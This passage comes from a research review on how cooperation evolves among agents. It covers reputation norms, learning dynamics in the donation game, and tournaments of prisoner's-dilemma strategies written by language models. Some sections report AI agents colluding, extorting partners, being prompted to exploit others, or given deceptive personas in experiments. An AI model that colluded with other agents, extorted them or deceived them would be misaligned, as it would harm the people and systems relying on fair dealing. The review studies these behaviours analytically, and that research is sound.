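The strict rule of the third stage yields no cooperation by itself, because a population made up only of such agents ends with everyone labelled bad. It helps by displacing the previous rule and allowing the tolerant one to spread. In eight further runs, each starting with a single action rule, the same tolerant rule won every time, so the starting mix made no difference at that setting. The error and mutation rates did affect the outcome. With 5% errors and 1% mutation, the population stayed at the second stage because too few strict agents established themselves. The researchers did not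 try removing the strict rule.

### Errors, and observers who disagree

If everyone shares the same opinion of each agent, as they might on a marketplace with a single public rating, cooperation can withstand a lot of noise. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) calculate how much in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. Under stern judging or simple standing, a good reputation lasts until the agent next acts as a donor. Before then, the agent is a recipient once on average, so a good reputation is worth one donation, b. If observers assign the wrong label with probability μ, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ. Helping therefore leaves the donor better off if (1 − 2μ)b is greater than c.

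Two further errors tighten the condition. Let e be the chance that an agent fails to help when it means to, and d the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. Both norms are then stable if

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − d)]

b has to exceed c by only about 0.4% when all three error rates are 0.1%, and by only about 54% even when all three are 10%. Stern judging and simple standing have exactly the same threshold, but agents who break the rules lose more under stern judging. This may explain why stern judging has done better in many simulations.

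The calculation assumes that opinions are public, and the ranking changes when they are private. Suppose that two observers use the same norm but one thinks the recipient good and the other thinks it bad. They watch the same donor:

| Norm | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning | they disagree | both say bad |
| Stern judging | they disagree | they disagree |
| Image scoring | both say good | both say bad |
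| Simple standing | both say good | they disagree |

Under stern judging, two agents who disagree about a recipient will always disagree about the donor too, whatever the donor does, while under image scoring the disagreement never spreads to the donor. This helps explain why stern judging contributed so little in the deletion runs with errors, where every agent kept its own opinions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among language-model agents, points out that classic models often assume centralised monitoring, which many decentralised systems lack.

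In larger groups, errors can make the outcome depend on the population's history. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which three players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which is then multiplied and shared equally. In all 128 of the most robust combinations of norm and strategy, a player with a good reputation contributes if both of the others have good reputations and withholds if exactly one has a bad reputation. In 12 of the 128, agents with a bad reputation had little or no way to regain a good one while few others had one. Nearly everyone in those populations ended up with a good reputation if enough agents started with one, and with a bad reputation otherwise.

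A strict norm that protects a cooperative population can also leave its members stuck with bad reputations after a run of bad luck. Wei and colleagues found that they don't stay stuck if wrongly assigned bad labels are not much more common than wrongly assigned good ones. Some mistaken good labels give the population a way to start cooperating again.

### How language models judge

Even if developers don't deliberately choose a norm for their agents, the agents will judge others in some way. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) measured how 21 language models make such judgments. They gave the models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person, along with the model's supposed prior opinion of the person needing help. The descriptions varied the names, the wording and the kind of help.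 The model then had to call the potential helper good or bad.

Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients but differed over refusing them, which put them between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Exceptions included Llama 3.3 70B, which came close to stern judging, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, which mixed image scoring with shunning. Models from the same developer did not always share a norm. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quite differently.

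Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 in which everyone adopted one norm and chose between always helping, never helping, and helping only the good. With b five times c, 1% errors and public reputations, the share of encounters in which donors helped was about:

- 96% under stern judging
- 75% under simple standing
- 51% under image scoring
- 24% under shunning

Shunning ranked last here, although it was indispensable for starting cooperation in the deletion studies. The two results are compatible because shunning was a passing stage among 16 competing norms in those studies, whereas here everyone follows it permanently.

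Llama 3.3 70B's judgements produced the most cooperation of the models compared when reputations were shared, but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements, which are close to image scoring, produced a moderate amount in both settings. A norm that works for agents on a platform with shared ratings may therefore fail among agents that each keep their own records.

Instructions changed the models' judgements, though not always usefully. When Pires and colleagues told four models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. Image scoring is a sensible choice when reputations are private, but when they are public it sustains less cooperation than simple standing. Asking the models to imagine themselves in the donor's place moved Phi-4 towards simple standing and Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning.

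These models are older, but Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with their three-player game. Given only the basic facts, both models almost always approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding. When the prompt added background on how norms sustain cooperation, they approved more often of withholding from a group in which both other players had bad reputations. They seldom approved of it when only one did, which is the case that matters most for stopping defection early. Wei and colleagues conclude that such models tend to be too forgiving as judges of reputation.

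Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) studied how people judge the same case in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*. In three experiments with 200 participants each, they asked people in Japan to rate someone who refused to help a person with a bad reputation. Most rated the refusal as neither good nor bad. They approved of helping such a person, as most of the language models did.

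None of these experiments let the models' norms compete, so they can't show which norm would spread first. But few of the models tested came close to shunning, and most judged in ways that the deletion studies associate with sustaining cooperation. The simulations suggest that agents with such norms would struggle if they entered a population of defectors in small numbers.

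## Learning agents that become unforgiving before they cooperate

In most of the models so far, a strategy spreads because agents copy or inherit it from others who earn more. An AI system in training usually adjusts its own behaviour instead, in small steps that raise its own score. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of such learners playing the donation game. Every population became unforgiving early on. Some then recovered and settled near generous tit-for-tat, while others ended at always defect. The outcome depended on whether the agents all learned at the same speed.

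### When it pays to cooperate more

Write r for an agent's p − q, which measures how strongly it responds to its partner's last move. In a very long game, agent 1's average payoff per round against agent 2 is

π = [b(q₁r₂ + q₂) − c(q₂r₁ + q₁)] / (1 − r₁r₂)

This is b times the rate at which agent 2 cooperates, minus c times the rate at which agent 1 does. A gradient learner works out how its payoff would change if it raised its own p or q very slightly. If x₂ is the partner's rate of cooperation, the two slopes are:

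- slope in p = (br₂ − c) × x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)
- slope in q = (br₂ − c) × (1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

A learner's net return on one more act of cooperation is br₂ − c, where r₂ is its partner's p − q. This return is positive only when r₂ exceeds c/b, the same threshold that limits generosity. The learner therefore gains by raising both p and q when its partner's r₂ is above this threshold, and by lowering both when it is below.

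The other factors determine how fast p and q change. Against a partner that nearly always defects, an agent rarely uses its p, so the slope in q is steep while the slope in p is almost flat. The factor 1/(1 − r₁r₂) grows large when both agents are highly reciprocal, because each move sets off a long chain of responses. With an error rate of 0.1%, this factor is 1 when either agent always defects and about 250 for two tit-for-tat agents, so a few very reciprocal partners can outweigh many defectors.

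### From random strategies to defection or generosity

Wolfe and Plotkin gave 2,500 agents random strategies and set b = 1 and c = 1/2. They kept every p and q between 0.001 and 0.999 to represent errors. At each step, every agent calculated its slopes against the whole population, then all agents moved at once, each by its slopes multiplied by its learning rate. In one condition, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates were random, between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average.

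In the first stage, forgiveness collapses. With these payoffs, an agent gains from cooperating more only if its partner's p − q exceeds one half, which is true of only one random strategy in eight. Wolfe and Plotkin calculate that both slopes are negative everywhere on the square at the start, so even tit-for-tat agents start to reciprocate less. In the first step, a tit-for-tat agent's p falls by about 0.03 if its learning rate is 0.2, but by less than 0.002 if its rate is 0.01.

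Slow learners gain from this delay. The fast learners soon reach the bottom of the square, and the population fills with agents that hardly ever cooperate. A slow learner that began with a high p and a high q has barely moved by then. In a population of only defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p, so the slow learner then becomes unforgiving too but keeps most of its willingness to return cooperation.

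In the second stage, every agent has the minimum q of 0.001. Unexpectedly, the equal learners have a higher average p, while the unequal learners include more outright defectors but their most reciprocal agents have a higher p than any equal learner.

The slopes show why those few agents matter so much. Suppose that everyone is at minimum forgiveness and that an agent's partners all play either tit-for-tat or always defect. Its p rises only if enough of them play tit-for-tat:

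| The agent's own p | Share of tit-for-tat partners needed for its p to rise |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (always defect) | 33% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 (tit-for-tat) | 0.0008% |

In a population of 2,500, an agent with p = 0.9 needs about 13 tit-for-tat partners to become more reciprocal, while an outright defector needs more than 800. Agents that are already reciprocal can therefore become more so before the others do, which increases the number of strict partners that everyone else meets.

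In the third stage, the equal learners move to always defect. Among the unequal learners, a group forms near tit-for-tat by about step 4,500, and its members start becoming more forgiving before any agent has left always defect. By step 5,800, every agent in the unequal population has a p of 0.999, and the average q is 0.41. The slowest learners are the most forgiving at this point because they take a wider path across the square.

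In the fourth stage, the agents slowly approach generous tit-for-tat, which has a q of 0.499 in this model. As the average q neared one half, some of the most forgiving agents raised their payoffs by returning less cooperation. The others responded by forgiving less, and all but one of the exploiters went back to full reciprocity. The last one still had a p of only 0.68 at step 25,000. Wolfe and Plotkin then ran a weighted sample of 125 agents for ten billion more steps, with faster learning, and this agent also moved very close to generous tit-for-tat. The swings died down here, whereas imitation with constant mutation tends to produce endless cycles.

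### Changing the learning rates halfway

Unequal learning rates might preserve reciprocity during the collapse, or they might help the population recover afterwards. Wolfe and Plotkin distinguished these explanations by changing the rates when the populations reached minimum forgiveness. Learners that started with unequal rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after switching to a single, sufficiently low rate, while those that started with equal rates still ended at always defect after switching to unequal ones. The distribution of p at minimum forgiveness had already determined the outcome, and the learning rates mattered because they had shaped that distribution.

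Their Theorem 1 gives a condition for each outcome, starting from a population in which everyone has the minimum q:

- **Defection:** Partners above the c/b threshold pull an agent's p up, and partners below it pull it down. Count each upward pull at the greatest strength it could have on any agent, and each downward pull at its weakest. If the total still points down, everyone reaches always defect in a finite number of steps.
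- **Cooperation:** Now take only the pull on an agent that always defects, which is the hardest to move. If the total points up, it points up for every other agent too, and everyone reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps. This holds only if forgiveness stays at its minimum throughout.

The restriction on the second part is serious. If agents can become more forgiving, their q may rise faster than their p, which shrinks p − q and gives others less reason to cooperate. In the full model, agents become more forgiving on the way to cooperation, so the proof covers only a simplified version of the recovery. The unequal learners in the main simulation had left minimum forgiveness before they met the condition. The part about defection needs no such restriction, and the equal learners met its condition by step 1,900.

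Many populations satisfy neither condition. In a mixture of tit-for-tat and always defect, the theorem guarantees the rise to tit-for-tat if more than a third of the agents play tit-for-tat, and it guarantees defection only if fewer than about one in 125,000 do. It therefore guarantees neither outcome in a population with one tit-for-tat agent among 2,500.

The defection half also shows that these learners need strict reciprocators to recover once forgiveness has collapsed, a point the simulations leave open. If every agent whose p − q exceeds one half were removed from a population at minimum forgiveness, all the remaining pulls would point down, and the population would be certain to end at always defect.

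### Recovering from a disturbance

Generous tit-for-tat is a fragile resting point. Its p − q equals c/b exactly, so its partner earns the same payoff whatever the partner does, and a learner surrounded by such partners gains nothing by changing its strategy. In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) studied populations that share one strategy and adjust it in small steps, using strategies that respond to both players' last moves. They found that every resting point in the interior of this larger strategy space also fixes the partner's payoff.

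If all agents become slightly too forgiving together, their p − q falls below the threshold and each gains by cooperating less. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that equal learners displaced in this way never return, provided their learning rate isn't too high. In a simulation, raising everyone's q by one millionth sent a population of equal learners back to minimum forgiveness and then to defection.

They then tried less uniform disturbances, moving a random fraction of the agents in each population a small random distance away from generous tit-for-tat. They ran 500 populations of 250 agents for each condition. Every agent returned to a p of 0.999 in all 500 populations with unequal learning rates, while no agent did in the populations with equal rates. The slow learners again stayed reciprocal while the others became less so, and this brought the others back. Cooperation lasted in these populations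 because they could rebuild it after losing it, but rebuilding takes time, and the agents earn lower payoffs in the meantime.

### What an unforgiving stage can predict

Agents became less forgiving before lasting defection as well as before cooperation, so a loss of forgiveness is not sufficient for cooperation. This weakens one common reading of the 1992 simulation, that a strict phase is a sign cooperation will follow. Average reciprocity was no better as a predictor, since it was higher in the population that failed to cooperate. The outcome depended on whether some agents combined a low q with a very high p, which makes a strategy strict rather than merely uncooperative.

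Learners don't always have to become unforgiving first. If all agents start at (0.9, 0.2) with the same low learning rate, they become more reciprocal and more forgiving from the first step, like a population that starts inside LaPorte and Nowak's cooperative region. The collapse in the simulations came from starting with random strategies, most of which don't reward cooperation enough.

The outcome still depends on the starting strategy when the cost of cooperating is low. LaPorte and colleagues set the cost to a tenth of the benefit and checked 6,561 evenly spaced strategies. If a whole population shared one of these strategies, small selfish adjustments would lower all four of its cooperation probabilities in 3,269 cases and raise all four in 1,424.

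The effect of unequal learning also has limits. Wolfe and Plotkin varied the payoffs and the spread of learning rates in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Cooperation was more common when b was larger relative to c and when the rates differed more. At some intermediate values of b/c, it emerged only if the rates differed enough, and at some low values it didn't emerge however much they differed. Under the same settings, populations of 10 often cooperated in some runs but not in others. In populations of 1,000, the settings almost completely determined the outcome, because large random samples of strategies resemble one another.

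Developers already update some AI agents more often than others, so it is plausible to assume that some agents learn more slowly. But a slow learner helps cooperation only if its strategy is worth preserving, because an agent that starts as a defector and seldom changes will defect for longer.

### Randomness and changing partners

Agents that all learn at the same rate can also escape defection if their learning is noisy. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to each update, these populations moved close to generous tit-for-tat. Noise keeps creating strategies that the collapse would otherwise have eliminated, much as mutation does in the imitation models. But noise didn't help isolated pairs escape defection. Of 1,000 pairs of noisy learners, 98.9% were cooperating in less than 5% of rounds by step 1,240.

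Changing partners can lead learners to cooperate even without added noise in the updates. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) compared 1,000 learners in fixed pairs with 1,000 who met a random partner at each step. All had the same learning rate and adjusted only to their current partner. With Axelrod's payoffs, the fixed pairs ended up with little more than the 1 point a round that mutual defectors get. The learners who changed partners also did badly at first, but eventually earned the full 3 points a round for mutual cooperation.

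McAvoy and colleagues tracked reactive strategies in an infinite population and found much the same succession as in 1992. After 400 steps, most agents had moved towards always defecting. Some stayed close to tit-for-tat, which gave the defectors they met a reason to cooperate. By step 10,000, most agents returned cooperation and forgave some defections. Agents in this model didn't copy each other, so the succession doesn't depend on imitation.

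These equal learners recovered while Wolfe and Plotkin's did not, which is a little puzzling. Part of the reason may be that an agent at the bottom of the square, which always defects, can't move lower when it meets another defector but does move up when it meets a strict reciprocator. If it instead averages over the whole population before moving, as Wolfe and Plotkin's agents do, the many defectors can cancel out the few reciprocators.

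Changing partners can't create reciprocity where none exists. McAvoy and colleagues point out that a population in which everyone starts by always defecting would stay that way forever. They also give an example in which the initial level of cooperation doesn't predict the outcome. Two pairs of learners both cooperate fully at first, but the pair that starts as unconditional cooperators ends up defecting, while the pair that starts with tit-for-tat keeps cooperating.

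### Learners that take a different route

Many reinforcement-learning agents choose moves by trial and error instead of calculating slopes. In Q-learning, for example, an agent keeps a running estimate of how much each move is worth in each situation, usually picks the higher-valued move and occasionally tries the other. If such agents remember both players' last moves, tit-for-tat isn't a stable outcome. Geng, Chen and colleagues explain why in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026). A learner facing tit-for-tat does best by always cooperating if it values the future enough, and by always defecting otherwise, so in either case it stops playing tit-for-tat itself. The robust form of cooperation for these learners is win-stay, lose-shift.

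Randomness also helps these learners reach cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two learners of a similar kind. When each update used exact averages, at most 40% to 50% of random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. The figure rose above 80% when the agents learned from a limited number of actual rounds, so that luck affected their estimates. Geng and colleagues likewise found that learners starting from defection escaped it sooner when they based each update on fewer rounds. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes one study in which occasional very large shocks to payoffs increased cooperation, but ordinary Gaussian noise did not.

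*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that learning agents can move from defection to cooperation without any strict reciprocators. The agents start out always defecting, but with optimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn. Mutual defection turns out worse than they expected, so they begin to cooperate after it. For a while, they cooperate only after both have defected, and defect even after both have cooperated. Defecting after mutual cooperation also turns out worse than they expected, so they begin to cooperate there too, which makes their strategy win-stay, lose-shift.

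The intermediate strategy is far from strict, since a constant defector could exploit it every second round. But it never meets one in self-play, because both players use the same estimates and change together. This removes the invasion barrier, which exists because a newcomer has to play against defectors who haven't changed. Two agents that run on the same model and learn from the same data might cooperate in this way, but the proof gives little reason to expect the same of agents from competing developers.

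The 1992 order returns when agents learn to choose among complete strategies instead of single moves. In another experiment by Geng and colleagues, each agent learned how often to use each of 100 reactive strategies, with b = 5 and c = 1. Always defect became the most common choice, followed by tit-for-tat and then a generous version with q = 0.24. After that, the agents cycled between generous and less sensible strategies while cooperating almost all the time. This supports the 1992 sequence less than it seems to, because the learning rule has nearly the same mathematical form as the 1992 rule for growing shares, and the researchers deliberately included a near copy of tit-for-tat.

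More sophisticated learners can learn to extort each other before they move towards cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks that could adapt to a partner during a 100-round match. Half of their matches were against other learners and half against random fixed strategies. Training with varied partners led the networks to adapt, which made them vulnerable to extortion. A new network trained against one of these adaptive players learned to extort it. When two extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

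The networks ended in mutual defection without the fixed strategies, and also when they were told whom they were facing instead of having to work it out from the partner's moves. Learning to recognise varied partners was therefore necessary for cooperation in this set-up. Weis and colleagues never blocked extortion while leaving everything else in place, so they didn't test whether extortion was necessary too.

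Agents that anticipate their partner's learning can reach strict reciprocity more directly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2018 experiment by Jakob Foerster and colleagues in which independently trained agents kept defecting, while agents that modelled how their partner would learn learned tit-for-tat. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a small language model trained with a related method cooperated with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defected against agents that always defected.

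## Competing strategies written by language models

A language model can write a strategy for an agent, so a developer doesn't have to train the agent on rewards. Several research groups have made such strategies compete in evolving populations. None varied the order in which strategies entered, so their evidence about order is indirect. Some did vary the starting mix, which matters because a strategy that fails only when rare may succeed if it arrives later or in a larger group.

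### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral programs

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts:

- **Default** described the game in the language of game theory.
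- **Refine** also made the model criticise its first answer and rewrite it.
- **Prose** disguised the dilemma as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and had the model adapt its answer to the game afterwards.

ChatGPT-4o turned all the descriptions into Python programs. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, and in the noisy version each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

Each population had 12 agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a random program with that attitude for every match. After every agent had played every other agent, the simulation copied one of them, with better odds for higher-scoring agents, and the copy replaced a random member. This repeated until all 12 agents had the same attitude. No new strategies entered during the process, so an attitude that died out could not return.

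Willis and colleagues ran 100 populations from each of two starting mixes, one with four agents of each attitude and one with eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind. If payoffs made no difference, the aggressive attitude would take over in 33% of runs from the first start and 67% from the second. It actually took over this often:

| Model and prompt | Even start | Even start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
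|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

Starting with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents is a fairly easy test for cooperation, because the neutral programs behaved much like the cooperative ones. They opened with cooperation and then followed something close to tit-for-tat, so two thirds of the agents reciprocated from the beginning. Starting with an aggressive majority is a harder test, and ChatGPT-4o's default programs did no better than chance on it.

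### Why ChatGPT-4o's cooperators only broke even

The published payoffs explain that result. Under the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive programs earned 1.81 points a round from each other, while its cooperative programs earned 1.55 from aggressive ones. The cooperative programs were too forgiving in these matches, cooperating in 37% of rounds and receiving cooperation in 26%. They earned 3.00 from each other, while aggressive programs earned 2.09 from them. In a large population, the cooperative programs would therefore have an invasion barrier of about 22%.

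In a population of 12, the barrier is higher because agents don't play themselves. When four agents are cooperative or neutral, each has only three similar partners among its eleven opponents, while an aggressive agent has four such partners to exploit. The totals at the start of these runs were almost identical:

- aggressive agent: 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37
- cooperative agent: 8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38

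By coincidence, the starting mix was almost exactly at the barrier, so the final outcome was mostly a matter of luck.

With only 12 agents, luck also strongly affects whether a strategy that starts below the barrier spreads. With these payoffs, a single cooperative or neutral newcomer among 11 aggressive agents would take over in about 8% of runs, almost as often as if it had no disadvantage. In a population of 1,000, its chance would be less than one in a billion. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether cooperative agents could enter a large market one at a time.

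### Newer models and Chinese laboratories

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 runs per condition, and the main finding held. Aggression took over less often than chance under every combination of model and prompt from an even start without noise, at rates between 2% and 27%. The rates from an aggressive majority without noise were also all below chance, ranging from 12% to 65%. OpenAI's result under the default prompt changed the most, from 66% with ChatGPT-4o to 22% with GPT-5.4 Mini.

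A second study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. GPT-5.4 Mini turned all the strategies into code. In the earlier extension, each provider's own model had done this, so differences between providers could have come from programming skill. With an even starting mix and no noise, aggressive strategies took over in 1% to 23% of runs. The takeover rate differed clearly between laboratories, and it averaged 5% under the default prompt, the same as for the four Western models.

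Cooperative agents won outright more often than neutral ones in six of the twelve Chinese combinations and ten of the twelve Western ones. This difference means little, because cooperative and neutral agents play almost identically, and recoding a tenth of the Chinese programs with DeepSeek's model raised the Chinese count from six to nine.

The payoffs in all three studies make it possible to calculate a barrier for cooperative programs entering a large population of aggressive ones. The table compares some of these barriers with the outcomes from an aggressive majority, both without noise:

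| Author of the programs | Prompt | Barrier | Aggressive takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Prose | 29% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose | 28% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prose | 23% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-4o | Default | 22% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Prose | 15% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 9% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | Default | under 0.1% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | none | 12% |
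| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refine | none | 59% |

Aggression usually won more often when the barrier was higher. Qwen3-Max had a very low barrier. Its aggressive programs never cooperated, and its cooperative programs cooperated with them in about one round in 1,000, as tit-for-tat does when it opens with cooperation against a constant defector. The cooperative programs were therefore strict enough to enter a hostile population without a separate strict strategy going first.

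The last row looks like an exception. Under Refine, self-criticism made Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs more willing to cooperate, which narrowed the payoff gap. At the start, cooperative programs earned about 66% more than aggressive ones under the default prompt but only 11% more under Refine, so luck had more influence. Aggressive takeovers were also less harmful under Refine, where aggressive programs earned 2.43 points a round from each other, against 1.00 under the default prompt. Self-criticism raised aggressive programs' payoffs relative to cooperative ones in all eight newer models, which Willis and colleagues had warned could be dangerous. But the share of aggressive takeovers is a poor measure of harm if the winners mostly cooperate.

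In both extensions, noise made aggressive takeovers from an even start more common in every combination. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides restrained aggression, because an agent can't tell an attempt at exploitation from an accident. Noise also narrowed the payoff gaps in their experiment, which by itself moves the outcome closer to chance. Narrower gaps can't fully explain the results for the Chinese models, because aggression won more often than chance from a noisy even start in seven of the twelve combinations. With Qwen3-Max's default programs, the rate of aggressive takeovers rose from 1% to 44%. The models wrote separate strategies for the noisy game, so some of that increase may come from worse programs rather than from the noise itself.

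All three studies varied the starting mix of attitudes but not their order of entry, since every attitude was present from the first generation. They also sorted programs by the attitude requested, not by how the programs responded to defection. A strict reciprocator and a forgiving one could both count as cooperative, so the results would not have shown one replacing the other.

### Groups in which nobody can single out a defector

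The cooperative results did not carry over to games with many players. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of six models and told it to be either collective or exploitative. The models wrote strategies for three 20-round games, which users played in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, the 64 highest earners kept their choices. Everyone else copied another user's model and attitude, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and then changed that choice at random 10% of the time.

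In the public goods game, exploitative strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most common at the end of all 100 runs, in groups of 4 and of 64. Exploitative strategies also won every run of a game in which half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. Collective strategies won only in a game about sharing a renewable resource, and only in groups of 4, where they won all 100 runs and the final populations captured 73% of the possible gain from cooperating. In groups of 64, exploitative strategies won that game, and the final populations captured only 5% of the possible gain.

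Larger groups weaken both the reward for cooperating and the threat of retaliation. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and split equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half of what it gave in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. A player that stops contributing because of one defector also hurts everyone who was still cooperating. When the game length was known, strategies also had a reason to defect in the last round. Clustering again gave collective strategies some protection in small groups, because a random group of four sometimes consists entirely of collective agents and then earns far more than the others.

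Willis and colleagues also found that newer models tended to produce worse results for the group when told to exploit. This seems to contradict Zúñiga Bolívar's report that cooperation persists, but the studies used different games, population sizes and update rules. The most obvious difference is that agents in the two-player experiments could withhold cooperation from a defector without harming anyone else.

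These evolutionary runs did not vary the starting mix or the order of entry. Each run began with users spread evenly over models and attitudes, and constant random changes reintroduced any that disappeared. In separate tests without selection, the researchers measured group payoffs for every mix of collective and exploitative strategies. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, payoffs in the public goods game rose above those of a purely exploitative group only when a majority of the agents were collective.

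### How long the agents expect to meet

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), the models chose every move themselves instead of writing a program in advance. Most tournaments began with a population of 24, made up of two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten classic strategies. After each of five phases, strategies gained or lost copies according to the square of their relative payoff. The researchers told the models the chance that a match would end after any given round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%.

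With Axelrod's payoffs, a single defection against tit-for-tat lowers a player's expected score when the chance of another round exceeds two thirds. Even a partner that retaliates forever can deter defection only if that chance is at least one half. So reciprocity can support cooperation in the first two conditions but not in the third.

In the third condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16. The other eight survivors were copies of suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection and then repeats its partner's last move. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and died out. Cooperation did not emerge even though suspicious tit-for-tat, a strict reciprocator, became common, because neither surviving strategy would cooperate first and the matches were too short to reward doing so.

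Neither strict nor forgiving strategies clearly won in the longer matches. With the older models and a 10% chance per round of a match ending, win-stay, lose-shift finished with six copies and grim trigger, which never forgives, with five. With newer models, an algorithm that inferred its opponent's strategy finished first with seven. Generous tit-for-tat, with q = 0.1, stayed at two copies in both runs but rose to four when the researchers put a random player back into the population after each phase. Forgiveness may help against a partner that defects at random, but each condition was run only once.

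When matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, the population with newer models did not change over five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a stable balance, but their rounding rule makes small populations look more stable than they are. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if it earns about 12% more than the average, so moderate differences in earnings may not change the population.

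The tournaments did not vary the starting mix of strict and forgiving strategies or the order in which they entered. Every ordinary strategy started with the same number of copies, and the random player that kept returning was neither strict nor forgiving.

### Selection among models when cooperation can pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, asked whether competition between models destroys cooperation or strengthens it. They tested six versions of models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. The models played each dilemma once without help and then with mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile:

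- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with 80% probability and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners but see their new partner's record.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, under rules they know in advance.
- **Contracts:** players can agree to pay each other for particular actions.

The researchers then simulated users switching to models that earned more. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

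| Mechanism | Even mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection lowered payoffs slightly because it removed the few models that still cooperated. With a mechanism, it removed models that played erratically or defected too often, and the remaining models cooperated almost completely. So selection can increase or reduce cooperation, depending on what the agents can do about defectors.

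Reputation was much less effective, with payoffs of 0.32 when players saw only their partner's own record and 0.23 when they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. There are no corresponding payoffs under selection, because the method for simulating it doesn't work for games in which partners keep changing. The models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, which is a poor basis for indirect reciprocity whatever their stated norm.

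Tewolde and colleagues always began selection with equal shares of the six models and didn't vary the starting mix or the order of entry. This matters because a population that begins with mostly defectors might keep defecting. They prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium with each mechanism, but universal defection remains one too. One of their examples suggests that timing could also affect a model's success. In a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff in the even mix but the second-lowest once the other models' shares had changed.

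### Messages and readable code

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) come closest to systematically measuring the effect of starting mixes, in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*. They gave copies of the model Gemma 3 12B a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona and had every pair play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with 10% noise. From the average payoffs, they calculated which personas would grow from every possible mix. Because each pair played only 15 matches, they repeated the calculation 2,000 times with resampled data.

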